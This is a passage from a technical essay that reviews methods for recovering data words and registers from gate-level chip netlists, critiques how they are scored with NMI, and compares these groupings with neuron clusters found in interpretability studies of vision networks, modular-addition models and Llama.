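| 8051 | 63% of 43 | 47% of 43 | 57% of 7 | 100% of 6 |

RELIC did better on two of the original netlists, and RELIC-FUN matched or beat it on all of the reoptimised ones. We would expect a change in this direction if optimisation disturbs structure more than function. But the numbers are very small, and the contrast for RSA comes from only seven flagged signals in total.

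All four signals that RELIC flagged in the reoptimised RSA chip were mistakes, since they belonged to the multiplier's data path. In the Ethernet controller, RELIC also wrongly flagged a number of bits from the cyclic redundancy check. In both cases, it failed to group a bit with the others in its word. Comparing functions can fix this when optimisation has only rearranged the gates. It doesn't help with d_3 in the earlier example, because the function itself differs from the others.

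Researchers often avoid the problem by testing on easy netlists. Karadağ and colleagues criticise evaluations on netlists in which the synthesis tool has not merged logic across module boundaries. They also point out that many methods need hand-tuned thresholds.

### Merging and splitting

Losing d_3 is a splitting error, in which the program divides one word into several groups. The opposite is a merging error, in which it puts different words into one group. Suppose a display controller stores a horizontal and a vertical position in two eight-bit registers, and one load signal copies both from the chip's inputs. All sixteen flip-flops share that control signal and have fan-in cones of the same shape and function, so the logic feeding them doesn't show where one number ends and the other begins. Lowering a similarity threshold generally causes more merging and raising it causes more splitting,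 but no threshold will separate these two registers.

Meade and colleagues also note that the meaning of the source code can change which words are correct without changing the netlist. For example, the designer of the display controller might have declared a single 16-bit register for the position, and synthesis could have produced exactly the same gates. They add that a synthesis tool may merge two redundant wires into one, which then belongs to two words.

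They also show why counting recovered words is a poor test. A program that lumps words A and B together has, in a sense, found every bit of both. To penalise merging, they use normalised mutual information (NMI), a standard measure of how well two groupings of the same items agree. Let T be the true grouping of N flip-flops, P the program's grouping, and |C| the number of flip-flops in a group C. Then

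H(T) = Σ (|C|/N) · ln(N/|C|), with the sum over all groups C in T,

and H(P) is the same sum over the groups in P. H is larger when there are many small groups. The mutual information I(T, P) measures how much knowing a flip-flop's group in P reveals about its group in T, and

NMI = 2 · I(T, P) / (H(T) + H(P)).

A perfect grouping scores 1. For the two eight-bit registers, putting all sixteen flip-flops in one group scores 0 because it doesn't separate the registers. Splitting each register into two halves scores 0.67. Putting each flip-flop in its own group scores 0.4, even though that grouping contains no words.

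Putting every flip-flop in its own group can get a high NMI on a chip with many short words. Each flip-flop's group then determines its true word, so I(T, P) = H(T). Since H(P) = ln N, the NMI is 2 · H(T) / (H(T) + ln N). A program's published NMI is evidence that it has found words only if it beats this score by a clear margin.

Meade and colleagues tested three methods against the registers in the source code. REWIND picks an ungrouped signal at random and groups it with every other ungrouped signal whose RELIC score with it is high enough. REBUS uses the same scores but starts from known input words and follows them forwards. REPCA describes each signal by a list of numbers, such as the sizes of its fan-in and fan-out at several depths, its gate type, and its distance to the nearest flip-flop. It then uses principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with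 a few weighted sums that capture most of the variation. Each signal becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and nearby points form a word. The baseline groups signals that share control signals.

The table gives their average NMI scores over a range of settings. The last column applies the formula for isolated flip-flops to their published values of N and H(T), assuming they used natural logarithms. That assumption is plausible because it implies typical word lengths of about 7 bits for the 8051 and 32 bits for the AES chip.

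| Netlist | True words | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Shared control signals | Every flip-flop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 405 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 (processor) | 133 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 8051 | 121 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| RSA | 16 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

On three of the four chips, REBUS's average score is almost exactly what a program would get by forming no groups, even though REBUS looks like the most dependable method and Meade and colleagues conclude that it partitions netlists consistently with modest accuracy. The averages include runs with very strict thresholds, which join few signals, so REBUS may do better at its best settings. REWIND's peak scores were higher than REBUS's on the MSP430 and the 8051. The clearest success in the table is the baseline's 0.90 on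 RSA, a chip with sixteen fairly long words, where shared control signals evidently separate the words well.

REPCA was at a disadvantage on the AES chip. It needs an estimate of the number of words to decide how close two points must be to be grouped together, and Meade and colleagues found that it performs poorly when the estimate is too low. They tried estimates from 4 to 200, but the chip has 405 words. An analyst with an unknown chip would usually have no good estimate.

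### Using position on the chip

Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues added another kind of evidence, the position of each element on the chip. They work on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Instead of gates, an FPGA has look-up tables, tiny memories that each store the truth table of a small function. One table can absorb several gates, so the structure of the original logic mostly disappears. But the configuration fixes where every element sits, and design tools tend to put related elements close together.

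The program first groups all elements that sit in the same small block of the chip, called a site. It then joins two groups if their average distance on the chip is at most 100 and their average graph edit distance is at most 3. For the distance on the chip, a step between sites counts as 1, a step between larger tiles as 5 and a step between clock regions as 25. Graph edit distance measures how much one piece of circuit must change to become the other. In a signal-processing circuit, the program correctly joined two blocks that handled bits 0–3 and bits 4–7 of the same word.

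The average NMI over thirteen designs was 0.73. Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues take a score of 0.5 or more as a sign that a program has inferred the real structure to a significant degree, but leaving every element on its own would again score higher, at least 0.74 on average. I calculated that minimum from the number of pairs of elements that truly belong together, because the paper reports this number but not H(T). If there are K such pairs, counting each in both orders, then H(T) is at least ln N − ln(1 + K/N).

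The pair counts show the two errors more clearly. In the table below, a low figure in the second column means a lot of merging, and a low figure in the third means a lot of splitting.

| Design | Joined pairs that belong together | True pairs that the program joined | NMI | NMI with every element alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risc_v (processor) | 32% | 51% | 0.78 | at least 0.80 |
| fpadd (adder for fractions) | 53% | 5% | 0.63 | at least 0.57 |
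| hilbert (signal processing) | 22% | 22% | 0.71 | at least 0.77 |
| graphics_accel | 9% | 11% | 0.55 | at least 0.57 |
| dct (image compression) | 27% | 6% | 0.76 | at least 0.73 |

The floating-point adder, fpadd, is the only one of the thirteen designs in which most of the pairs of wires the program joined belong together. The program still does much better than guessing. In the risc_v design, only 2% of all pairs belong together, and a joined pair is about sixteen times as likely to be correct as a random one. But an analyst would need to check the program's groups before treating them as words.

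Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues also synthesised one design in several ways and found no significant effect on NMI, but their pair counts suggest a larger effect. With a ten-nanosecond clock and default settings, the program joined 14% of the true pairs. When they set the synthesis tool to optimise for area, the program joined 5%, while the NMI fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

### Learned comparisons

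A trained model can also learn which cones to treat as similar. *ReBERT*, by Zhang, Davoodi and Topaloglu, adapts BERT, a neural network for processing text. Text is a sequence, but a fan-in cone branches like a tree. According to *Best Paper Candidate* (2024), a notice from WISCAD, a computer-aided design group at the University of Wisconsin, the program writes the circuit as a sequence of tokens and gives each gate a code for its position in the tree. In principle, a model like this could learn that a missing branch at the top of a word is common and harmless, so nobody would have to set a threshold for it by hand. It could not use cones to separate the display controller's two position registers, though, because their cones are identical and the model would receive the same input for both.

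Researchers have since used large language models for the larger task of writing readable source code for a netlist. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to judge the result without the designer's original. The recovered code must be formally equivalent to the netlist, and it must also use far fewer Boolean operators, because a gate-by-gate copy would pass the equivalence test too. The limit on operators resembles the demand for short descriptions in the aggregation problem. It should discourage splitting, since code that treats d_3 separately needs extra operations. Merging is harder to penalise this way, because code with one 16-bit position register would be equivalent to the netlist and about as short as code with two 8-bit registers. The horizontal and vertical positions may go to different parts of the chip, but a comparison of fan-in cones doesn't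 use that evidence.

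## How does the flow of data reveal further words and whole registers?

In the display controller, the horizontal position might pass through one multiplexer and the vertical position through another, each with its own select signal. A bitslice search would then find two eight-bit multiplexers, and the wires into each lead back to eight of the sixteen flip-flops. A known word in one part of a chip can therefore show which bits belong together in another. Some programs trace the word's value through the gates, while others use only the connections between flip-flops.

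### Following a word through gates

Subramanyan and colleagues start with the words at the inputs and outputs of the modules that their bitslice search finds. Their program then looks for conditions under which each bit of a known word reaches a new wire, either unchanged or inverted. This is word propagation. Trying every value of a 32-bit word would take over four billion simulations, so the program simulates the gates with symbols. Each wire carries one of five values:

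- 0
- 1
- D, which stands for a bit of the known word, whether that bit is 0 or 1
- not-D, the opposite of D
- X, which means unknown

The gates follow the usual rules where possible. D AND 1 is D, and D AND 0 is 0. X AND 0 is also 0, because a 0 on either input makes the output 0, but X AND 1 is X. The scheme resembles Roth's D-calculus, an older technique from circuit testing.

The journal paper illustrates this with a circuit that has two three-bit words, u and v, and a control bit c. It outputs the negation of u when c is 0 and the negation of v when c is 1. One way to build it, for i = 1, 2, 3, is

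- n = NOT c
- p_i = u_i NAND n
- q_i = v_i NAND c
- w_i = p_i AND q_i

Suppose the program has already found the word u. To find where u might go, it collects the gates that u's bits drive and groups their outputs by gate type and input pin. This makes p_1, p_2 and p_3 a candidate word. The program then lists the possible control wires, which are those at most a few gates behind every bit of the candidate. Here they are n and c.

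To check the guess, the program sets every bit of u to D, tries 0s and 1s on the control wires, and sets all other inputs to X. If p passes, the program treats it as a known word and repeats the procedure to reach w. The table shows both steps together.

| Wire | Value when c = 0 | Value when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u_i | D | D |
| v_i | X | X |
| n | 1 | 0 |
| p_i | not-D | 1 |
| q_i | 1 | X |
| w_i | not-D | X |

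When c is 0, w is the negation of u. No particular number appears in the table, so this holds for all eight values of u and every value of v. Starting from v instead shows that w is the negation of v when c is 1. Together, the ten gates compute "if c then not v, else not u".

The method can miss words because X discards information. For example, (D AND s) OR (D AND NOT s) always equals D, but the simulation gives X if s is unknown. The program also tries control wires only three at a time, so it can miss a word that passes through only when four signals have the right values. It can also report a word that isn't there, because the paper gives every bit of the word the same symbol. D AND D is D, so a gate that combines two different bits would seem to pass one of them on. A careful program would check that each output depends on only one bit of the word, as each one does in the example.

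Propagation can multiply the number of words. In their 2013 conference paper, Subramanyan and colleagues began with 758 words on the RISC FPU and reported 2,461 propagated words. They carried words across structurally identical gates without the symbolic check, and later found the symbolic version more effective. Both versions show that bits travel together, but not that they form one number. If an initial group mixes bits from two registers and all of them pass through inverters, propagation produces a second wrong word, so the 2,461 words are best regarded as candidates.

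Words on both sides of a block of logic also make it possible to test what the block does. Suppose that a block C receives a word x and some control inputs y, and that R is a reference operation such as negation. A solver looks for a setting of y that makes the two agree for every x:

∃y ∀x: C(x, y) = R(x).

The group found the arithmetic unit of the oc8051 this way, with a different setting of y for each operation. They knew from the processor's instruction set which operations to try and how wide the words were. An analyst with an unfamiliar custom chip may not have that information.

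### Sorting flip-flops by their neighbours

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, DANA, that discards the gates almost entirely. It keeps the flip-flops and draws an arrow from one to another wherever a path of gates connects them. It then uses these arrows and the clock and control signals to group the flip-flops into registers.

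No single clue is reliable enough. One reset signal may cover several registers, for instance, so grouping by control signals alone merges them. DANA therefore has nine procedures, called passes, that each turn one grouping into another:

- Four passes merge groups that have the same predecessor groups or the same successor groups. Two of them do this once, and the other two repeat it until nothing changes.
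- Two split a group if its flip-flops have different predecessor groups or different successor groups.
- Two merge groups whose flip-flops have matching numbers of predecessors or successors.
- One merges groups with the same clock and control signals.

DANA merges flip-flops only if they share their clock and control signals and belong to the same stage, meaning that data reaches them at the same point on its way through the chip. To estimate the stages, it starts by assuming that all the flip-flops fed by one flip-flop are in the same stage, as are all those that feed one flip-flop.

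Suppose the horizontal position in the display controller feeds a register H, the vertical position feeds a register V, and H and V have different load signals. Every flip-flop starts in its own group. The control-signal pass puts the sixteen position bits into one group, the bits of H into another, and the bits of V into a third. A splitting pass then finds that eight of the position bits lead to H and eight lead to V, and separates them. The splitting pass has to run second because it needs the H and V groups.

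DANA tries every combination of two passes, which gives up to 81 groupings. Albartus and colleagues found that longer sequences took more time and changed almost nothing. The program then counts how many groupings contain each group. Among the group with the highest count and any others within 10% of that count, it picks the one that would leave the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. It discards any groups that overlap with the chosen one, then picks again until none remain. Any leftover flip-flops become groups of one. The result is the starting point for another round, and the program stops when a round produces a grouping that has come up before.

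Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open-source designs. They synthesised each design for both a custom chip and an FPGA, and used the flip-flops' original names, which DANA did not see, to work out the true registers. The table gives DANA's NMI scores, where 1 is a perfect match. For the last two columns, DANA also received a list of expected register widths and gave priority to groups of those sizes.

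| Design | Custom chip | FPGA | Custom chip, widths given | FPGA, widths given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (encryption) | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DES (encryption) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PRESENT (encryption) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| RSA (encryption) | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| SHA-3 (hashing) | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| edge (processor) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
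| ibex (processor) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| open8 (processor) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| OpenTitan (system-on-chip) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

These scores are much stronger evidence than most scores in the previous section, where leaving every flip-flop ungrouped often did just as well. On DES, leaving all 1,976 flip-flops ungrouped would score about 0.67, given the register widths that Albartus and colleagues describe. DANA scores 0.84 without being given the widths and 0.98 with them. Its lowest score on a processor is 0.93, while ungrouped flip-flops scored about 0.8 on the two processors that Meade and colleagues used, a large gap, although the chips were different.

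The two lowest scores come from a merging error and a splitting error. In each of the sixteen rounds of DES, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group. In the custom-chip version of SHA-3, it split one long register into pieces of around 32 bits. Albartus and colleagues argue that such results aren't wrong, since an analyst can still see the sixteen rounds. That is reasonable if the analyst wants a map of the chip, but anyone looking for words still has to divide the 120 bits, because they don't hold a single value.

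Albartus and colleagues also criticise earlier programs for relying on "magic" values, such as thresholds and search depths, because an analyst with an unknown chip can't tell which settings are right. DANA's user doesn't have to set any. The 10% margin and the minimum size of eight are still thresholds, but the developers fixed them in advance. They favoured larger groups because data mostly flows through larger registers, while smaller ones tend to handle control. This suits processors but could work poorly for designs with many four-bit words.

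They also tried merging and splitting groups by the shape of the logic between flip-flops, the kind of evidence that fan-in comparisons rely on. This made the results worse on almost every design. One likely reason is that optimisation often rearranges gates without changing which flip-flops feed each other.

The arrows can also suggest what a register is for. OpenTitan is a security chip with about 22,000 flip-flops, and its designers advertise AES-256 encryption. Among the widest registers DANA found was a 256-bit register that fed itself and a 128-bit register, but the 128-bit register never fed back into it. This suggested that the 256-bit register held the AES key, because the key changes each round and affects the data, but the data doesn't affect the key. The official specification confirmed this. The group also looked for the program counter, which holds the address of the current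 instruction. It should have 31 bits, because its lowest bit is always 0 and needs no flip-flop. When they prioritized that width, only 17 candidates remained.

### Putting the bits in order

DANA groups flip-flops into registers but does not order them, because every flip-flop in a plain register does the same job. Subramanyan and colleagues sometimes recovered the order by propagating words from adders and subtractors, whose carry chains are ordered.

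Carry chains are easier to find on many FPGAs because these chips have dedicated carry elements. According to *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, the carry element in Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs handles four bit positions. In an adder, each position has one pin that receives the XOR of the input bits a and b, and another that receives either a or b. If the XOR is 1, the element passes on the carry from the position below. If it is 0, a and b are equal and the new carry has the same value, so either bit can supply it. The pins are numbered from 0 to 3, and the top carry output connects to the next element. A program can therefore start at the element with no neighbour below it and read off the positions in order.

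If the chain doesn't separate the two operands, the analyst can group the flip-flops that supply the inputs and use the chain to order each group. In tests on real designs, a set of tools built around this analysis assigned between 34% and 100% of the elements to a known operation or module.

Custom chips have no such ready-made elements, and heavy optimisation can make an adder's carry chain hard to recognise. Ho, Chung and colleagues, in *WolFEx*, instead recover the order from algebra. They treat each bit as an ordinary number that is either 0 or 1, so that every gate becomes a formula:

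- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

The program writes the output word as a number, y_0 + 2y_1 + 4y_2 and so on. It then replaces each wire with the formula for its gate, working backwards until only inputs remain. To add two single bits, for example, a circuit outputs a XOR b as the low bit and a AND b as the high bit. Its value is

(a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b.

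The products cancel and leave plain addition. For two-bit inputs, the same procedure gives a_0 + b_0 + 2a_1 + 2b_1. The coefficients are the place values from the formula for a word, so a wire with coefficient 2^i holds bit i. The polynomial depends only on the function, so it is the same however the synthesis tool arranged the gates.

Addition alone doesn't show whether a_1 belongs with a_0 or with b_0, but multiplication does. The product of two two-bit numbers is

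(a_0 + 2a_1)(b_0 + 2b_1) = a_0b_0 + 2a_1b_0 + 2a_0b_1 + 4a_1b_1.

The factor that multiplies a_0 is b_0 + 2b_1, and the factor that multiplies a_1 is twice that. The factor for b_1 is 2a_0 + 4a_1, which is not a multiple of the factor for a_0. So a_1 belongs in the same word as a_0, and b_1 doesn't. WolFEx checks whether each candidate wire's factor is 2^i times that of the word's lowest bit.

The calculation must start from an ordered output word. Ho and colleagues identify the lowest few bits from their fan-in cones, since each low output of an adder or multiplier depends on all the inputs that affect the output below it, plus some more. They apply the algebra to only those bits. Leaving out the higher bits adds terms to the polynomial, but if k bits remain, the coefficients of those terms are multiples of 2^k, so the program can remove them. It then builds a wider circuit with the same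 function and matches the remaining wires to it one by one.

Ho and colleagues tested this version on 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest, ignoring the labels on the input and output pins. Of the 26 circuits with multi-bit outputs, it recovered the functions of all those outputs in 17 and some of them in another two. It had trouble with powers such as X² or 2^X, which are hard to recognise until the bits of X are in order. WolFEx can also fit integer coefficients to sampled values of whole words, but this can't recover the bit order because the samples can't be read as numbers until the order is known. The test circuits were purely arithmetic blocks without flip-flops, so an analyst would probably get worse results on a complete chip.

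### Recovering a whole chip

Klix and colleagues had to combine several of these techniques to understand "Maggie", Apple's name for the FPGA behind the iPhone 7's vibration motor. Its netlist had 5,046 elements, including 3,241 look-up tables and 422 carry gates. The look-up tables hid most of the multiplexers, so the team first broke the tables down into simpler parts, which produced 1,619 one-bit multiplexers.

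They then found the adders and counters with a program that traced the carry chains, added nearby logic to make candidate modules, and used a solver to check whether each candidate computed a sum, a difference or a count. They also used DANA to group flip-flops into registers, but had to modify it because the original can misclassify control flip-flops as data and put them into a register. DANA works in rounds, so one such error spoils the grouping of neighbouring registers. The modified version leaves registers the team has already identified unchanged and uses them to help group the rest.

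Another program grouped the one-bit multiplexers by their select signals. One signal often controls several words, so a group sometimes contained more than one word. If a 32-bit multiplexer fed two 16-bit registers, the program split it into two 16-bit multiplexers. It could then use the new boundary to split neighboring multiplexers, and it repeated this until nothing changed.

Besides the 118 registers, the automatic methods found 35 arithmetic structures and 160 multiplexers, for a total of 3,251 gates. The team assigned another 1,319 gates by hand, which brought the total to 83% of the simplified netlist. Nearly half of the gates assigned by hand belonged to the control logic, where several controllers were so entangled that the team often couldn't separate them.

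To find the bit order, Klix and colleagues started with structures whose order was clear: adders, counters, memory blocks and the chip's four multiplier units. The order of an adder's output, for instance, carries over to the register that stores it, and from there to the next multiplexer. The program accepted an order only if the evidence from neighbouring structures was consistent. It assigned an order to 605 of the 843 groups of pins outside the control logic, or about 72%. One register can account for two groups, since its inputs and outputs count separately.

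The team couldn't check these orders against Apple's design, so they later tested an improved version on open-source circuits. This version can handle some conflicts in the evidence. If one neighbour gives three bits positions 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, both imply the same order, and the program numbers the bits from 0. If two neighbours give one order and a third gives another, the program uses the majority order. On average, the program ordered 86% of the groups, and 97% of those orders were correct. The test used the true registers, so it didn't measure how often a wrong grouping leads to a wrong order. The team found processors harder than signal-processing circuits, because processors use different parts of the same register for many operations.

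The ordered words alone did not explain Maggie's behaviour, which also depended on control logic and on data from the phone. Klix and colleagues inserted a small circuit board between the chip and the phone to record the signals between them, then replayed the recordings in a simulation of the netlist. This let them watch complete numbers move through the chip. Almost all the arithmetic took place in the four multiplier units, so they traced each unit's inputs back to their sources and wrote the equations as a Python script. A signal-processing expert read the script and recognised a controller that measures the motor's movement and corrects its drive signal.

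The work took months, mainly because the team had to build most of the tools. With the improved tools, they analysed a second signal-processing circuit in a few days. This time they had the original design, and the registers the program found matched it perfectly (an NMI of 1.00), as did the order of every group of bits. That makes the results for Maggie more believable, but the second circuit was about a fifth of Maggie's size.

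### Can others reproduce the results?

Klix and colleagues wanted to use existing programs for the control logic. Some had no public version, and one set of tools was available only in compiled form and couldn't read FPGA netlists. Other methods relied on each controller forming its own closed loop in the netlist, with every gate in the loop able to influence every other. But in Maggie, one such loop contained more than 5,000 gates.

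Karadağ and colleagues found similar problems throughout the field, including the idealised assumptions and hand-tuned thresholds mentioned earlier. They also found that much of the work is hard to reproduce. The 187 papers they surveyed, 77 of them mainly about netlist analysis, produced only 30 published tools, datasets and other research materials. Two research assistants tried to reproduce the key results for each item, spending at least six hours before giving up, and succeeded for only seven.

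The other results may still be correct. Every tool the assistants could obtain ran, and the failures came from missing programs, data, correct answers or scoring tools, which the assistants didn't request from the original researchers. The 30 items also include work on photographing chips and reading FPGA configuration files, so the figure isn't a success rate for word recovery. But it means that few of the field's published accuracy figures have had an independent check. Missing correct answers are a particular problem because without them nobody can tell whether a program has recovered the designer's words or only a plausible grouping of the same wires.

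## Do neurons ever form groups as the bits of a word do?

DANA can group flip-flops using little more than which ones feed which, because each flip-flop depends on only some of the others. But in a typical neural network layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so all the fan-in cones are the same size. Any sign of grouping has to come from the values of the weights or from the activations.

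Grouping neurons also makes little sense unless the individual neurons mean something. Because of superposition, many don't. But researchers have found networks whose neurons are easier to interpret, and some of those neurons form groups.

### Rotated copies in vision networks

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, designed to apply the same weights at every position in the image, so it has copies of each detector at different positions. Olah and colleagues also found copies that the designers had not built in. For example, ten neurons respond to curves, each in a different orientation.

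The weights of these copies match too. Let W(a → b) be the weight from neuron a in one layer to neuron b in the next, and let T(a) be the rotated copy of a. Then, approximately,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The paper illustrates this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, spaced 90° apart. Each later detector has positive weights from the early detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. If the symmetry were exact, the 16 connections would follow only four patterns, one for each angle between the two detectors. (Each connection is itself a small grid of weights, and the grid rotates as well.)

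The adder has the same symmetry if T means "move up one bit position". Moving every input bit up one place moves the output up one place, as long as the result still fits. For example, 13 + 6 = 19 becomes 26 + 12 = 38. Rotating an image moves the response from one curve detector to another. Olah and colleagues compare these families of detectors to an inlined function, whose code the compiler pastes in wherever the program calls it. A bitslice is also much like an inlined function, and in both cases an analyst who understands one copy understands them all.

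The copies are harder to find in a network. A neuron in InceptionV1 can have over a hundred inputs at each position, compared with six in a bitslice search, and to match two curve detectors we need to know which of their inputs are rotated copies of each other. Olah and colleagues put considerable work into searching the neurons for families. Some families lack a copy, and some neurons have slightly different connections from the rest of their family. A graded score like RELIC's would tolerate these irregularities better than an exact test. Researchers can also check a family directly by rotating an image that activates one detector and seeing whether the others respond in turn.

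The group also trained a network in which half of the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. It classified images very poorly, but it developed counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. The group had expected these counterparts, so their appearance is some evidence that the families are real, although the comparison was qualitative.

It is less clear that ten curve detectors make up a word. Together they represent the orientation of a curve, and later neurons combine several of them to detect circles. But each one also has a meaning of its own ("a curve facing this way"), unlike the third bit of a number, which means very little alone. The family is more like the outputs of a decoder, with one neuron for each orientation. After the early layers, rotated families become less common, and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts,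 are more typical.

### Neurons that share a frequency

Networks trained on arithmetic have groups of neurons that are more like words. In modular addition, we add two numbers, divide by a fixed number P and keep the remainder, as on a clock with P hours. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to do this for P = 113. The paper found that the network represents each number a by angles of the form w·a, where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k = 14, the angle goes round the circle about 14 times as a goes from 0 to 112.

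The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of its 512 neurons, 433 (85%) closely followed a formula with only one of these frequencies. Nanda and colleagues grouped the neurons by frequency, with 44 in the group for frequency 14, for example. The output weights supported this grouping. Across the 113 possible answers, the weights from those 44 neurons consisted almost entirely of a sine wave and a cosine wave at frequency 14. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with their formulas, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change.

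He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such a cluster works in a simpler network, with one layer of 512 neurons and P = 23. After training, each neuron's input weight for the number a was proportional to cos(wa + φ), where the phase φ is the starting point of the wave. The neuron adds its weights for a and b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 · cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

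It then applies a ReLU. He and colleagues found that the trained network still got every answer right when they replaced the ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra easier. Squaring the sum gives the activation

h = A · (1 + cos(θ + 2φ)), with θ = w(a + b) and A = 2 · cos²(w(a − b)/2).

θ is the angle of the answer, and A is the same for every neuron in the cluster. The cosine addition formula gives

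cos(θ + 2φ) = cos 2φ · cos θ − sin 2φ · sin θ.

Each neuron therefore combines the two coordinates of the angle, cos θ and sin θ, in proportions that depend on its phase. If the cluster has N neurons, at least three, and the values of 2φ are evenly spaced around the circle, two weighted sums separate the coordinates:

Σ cos 2φ · h = (N/2) · A · cos θ

−Σ sin 2φ · h = (N/2) · A · sin θ

The trained network had almost exactly what these sums need. The phases in each cluster were close to evenly spread, and each neuron's output weight for a possible answer c was proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). Adding up the cluster's outputs gives a score for c that is proportional to

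cos θ · cos wc + sin θ · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the correct answer.

### What one neuron tells us about the angle

Suppose P = 12, as on an ordinary clock, and k = 1, so each hour is 30°. A cluster has three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120°. The inputs are 9 and 6, which add to 15, or 3 o'clock, so θ is 90°. The inputs are three hours apart, so A is 1.

| Phase of the neuron | Activation | Answers that would give this activation if A = 1 |
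|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 or 9 |
| 60° | 0.13 | 1 or 3 |
| 120° | 1.87 | 3 or 5 |

Each neuron leaves two possible answers, and only 3 fits every neuron. One bit of a number also leaves several possibilities, which the other bits narrow to one. We need a neuron's phase to interpret it, somewhat as we need a bit's position in a word. But we can read the phase from the neuron's own weights, so we don't need anything like a carry chain to find it.

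Clusters differ from words in two ways. If the inputs are 9 and 3, A is 0 and none of the three neurons responds, so the cluster gives no information about the answer. A can't be exactly 0 when P is odd, but it can be small, and the network then depends on its other frequencies. Clusters are also much more redundant than words. The 44 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' cluster represent only two coordinates, so losing one neuron should do little damage, while losing the top bit of an eight-bit number can change its value by 128.

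Comparing neurons in pairs is an unreliable way to find a small cluster. If two neurons have phases 90° apart, their input weights have a similarity of zero. Their activations may not match well either. The formula for h implies that, over all pairs of inputs, the correlation between two neurons in a cluster is

0.4 + 0.6 · cos 2Δ,

where Δ is the difference between their phases. For any two neurons in the clock example, it is only 0.1. A large cluster is easier to find because each neuron has neighbours with almost the same phase, so a program could link the whole cluster through a chain of similar pairs. The most direct clue is the shared frequency, but we can only see the waves if we know which input stands for which number. Co-activation would be even less useful on a chip, because the bits of a uniformly random number are uncorrelated.

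### How regular are the clusters?

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting points. Each had three or four key frequencies, and no frequency appeared in every network. A network needs several because one frequency doesn't separate all the answers well. At k = 14, answers 8 apart have almost the same angle, while at k = 35 they are nearly opposite. The full answer is therefore spread over several clusters, much as a word is spread over several bits.

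The network studied by He and colleagues used all 11 available frequencies, with about 47 neurons for each. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a more general form of modular addition, with frequencies and phases spread evenly across the neurons. The phases don't have to be carefully arranged. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of ReLU neurons with random phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

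Other results are less tidy. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the number of frequencies depends on the learning rule. To keep 95% of their accuracy, networks trained in a standard way needed 6.7 frequencies on average, while those trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work also found that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. So even for this one task, we can't assume that an unfamiliar network has the clusters we expect.

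### Addition neurons in a language model

A language model trained on ordinary text can have similar clusters. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on plain addition and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They copied parts of the activations from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This showed that the model combines the two numbers in layer 18. They then looked for neurons in that layer whose output weights point strongly towards the part of the activation space that represents the sum.

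Setting 28 neurons to zero, about 0.2% of those in the layer, cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping these 28 and setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Grouping the neurons by their output weights gives the same clusters, because the output weights of different clusters are perpendicular.

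The cluster with period 2 has two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones, as the lowest bit of a binary number does. When Feucht and colleagues set both neurons to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or the reverse. A fault in the lowest bit of an adder's output would also make the answer wrong by one. The other clusters don't correspond to single bits, and their periods are better suited to decimal numbers.

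This is probably the closest thing to a word found so far among neurons in a language model, but it comes from one model and one kind of task. The search also probably missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the drop to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. The researchers had to know what the model was computing before they could find the neurons, whereas a chip analyst can often find an adder without knowing that the chip adds.

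### Circuits made of neurons

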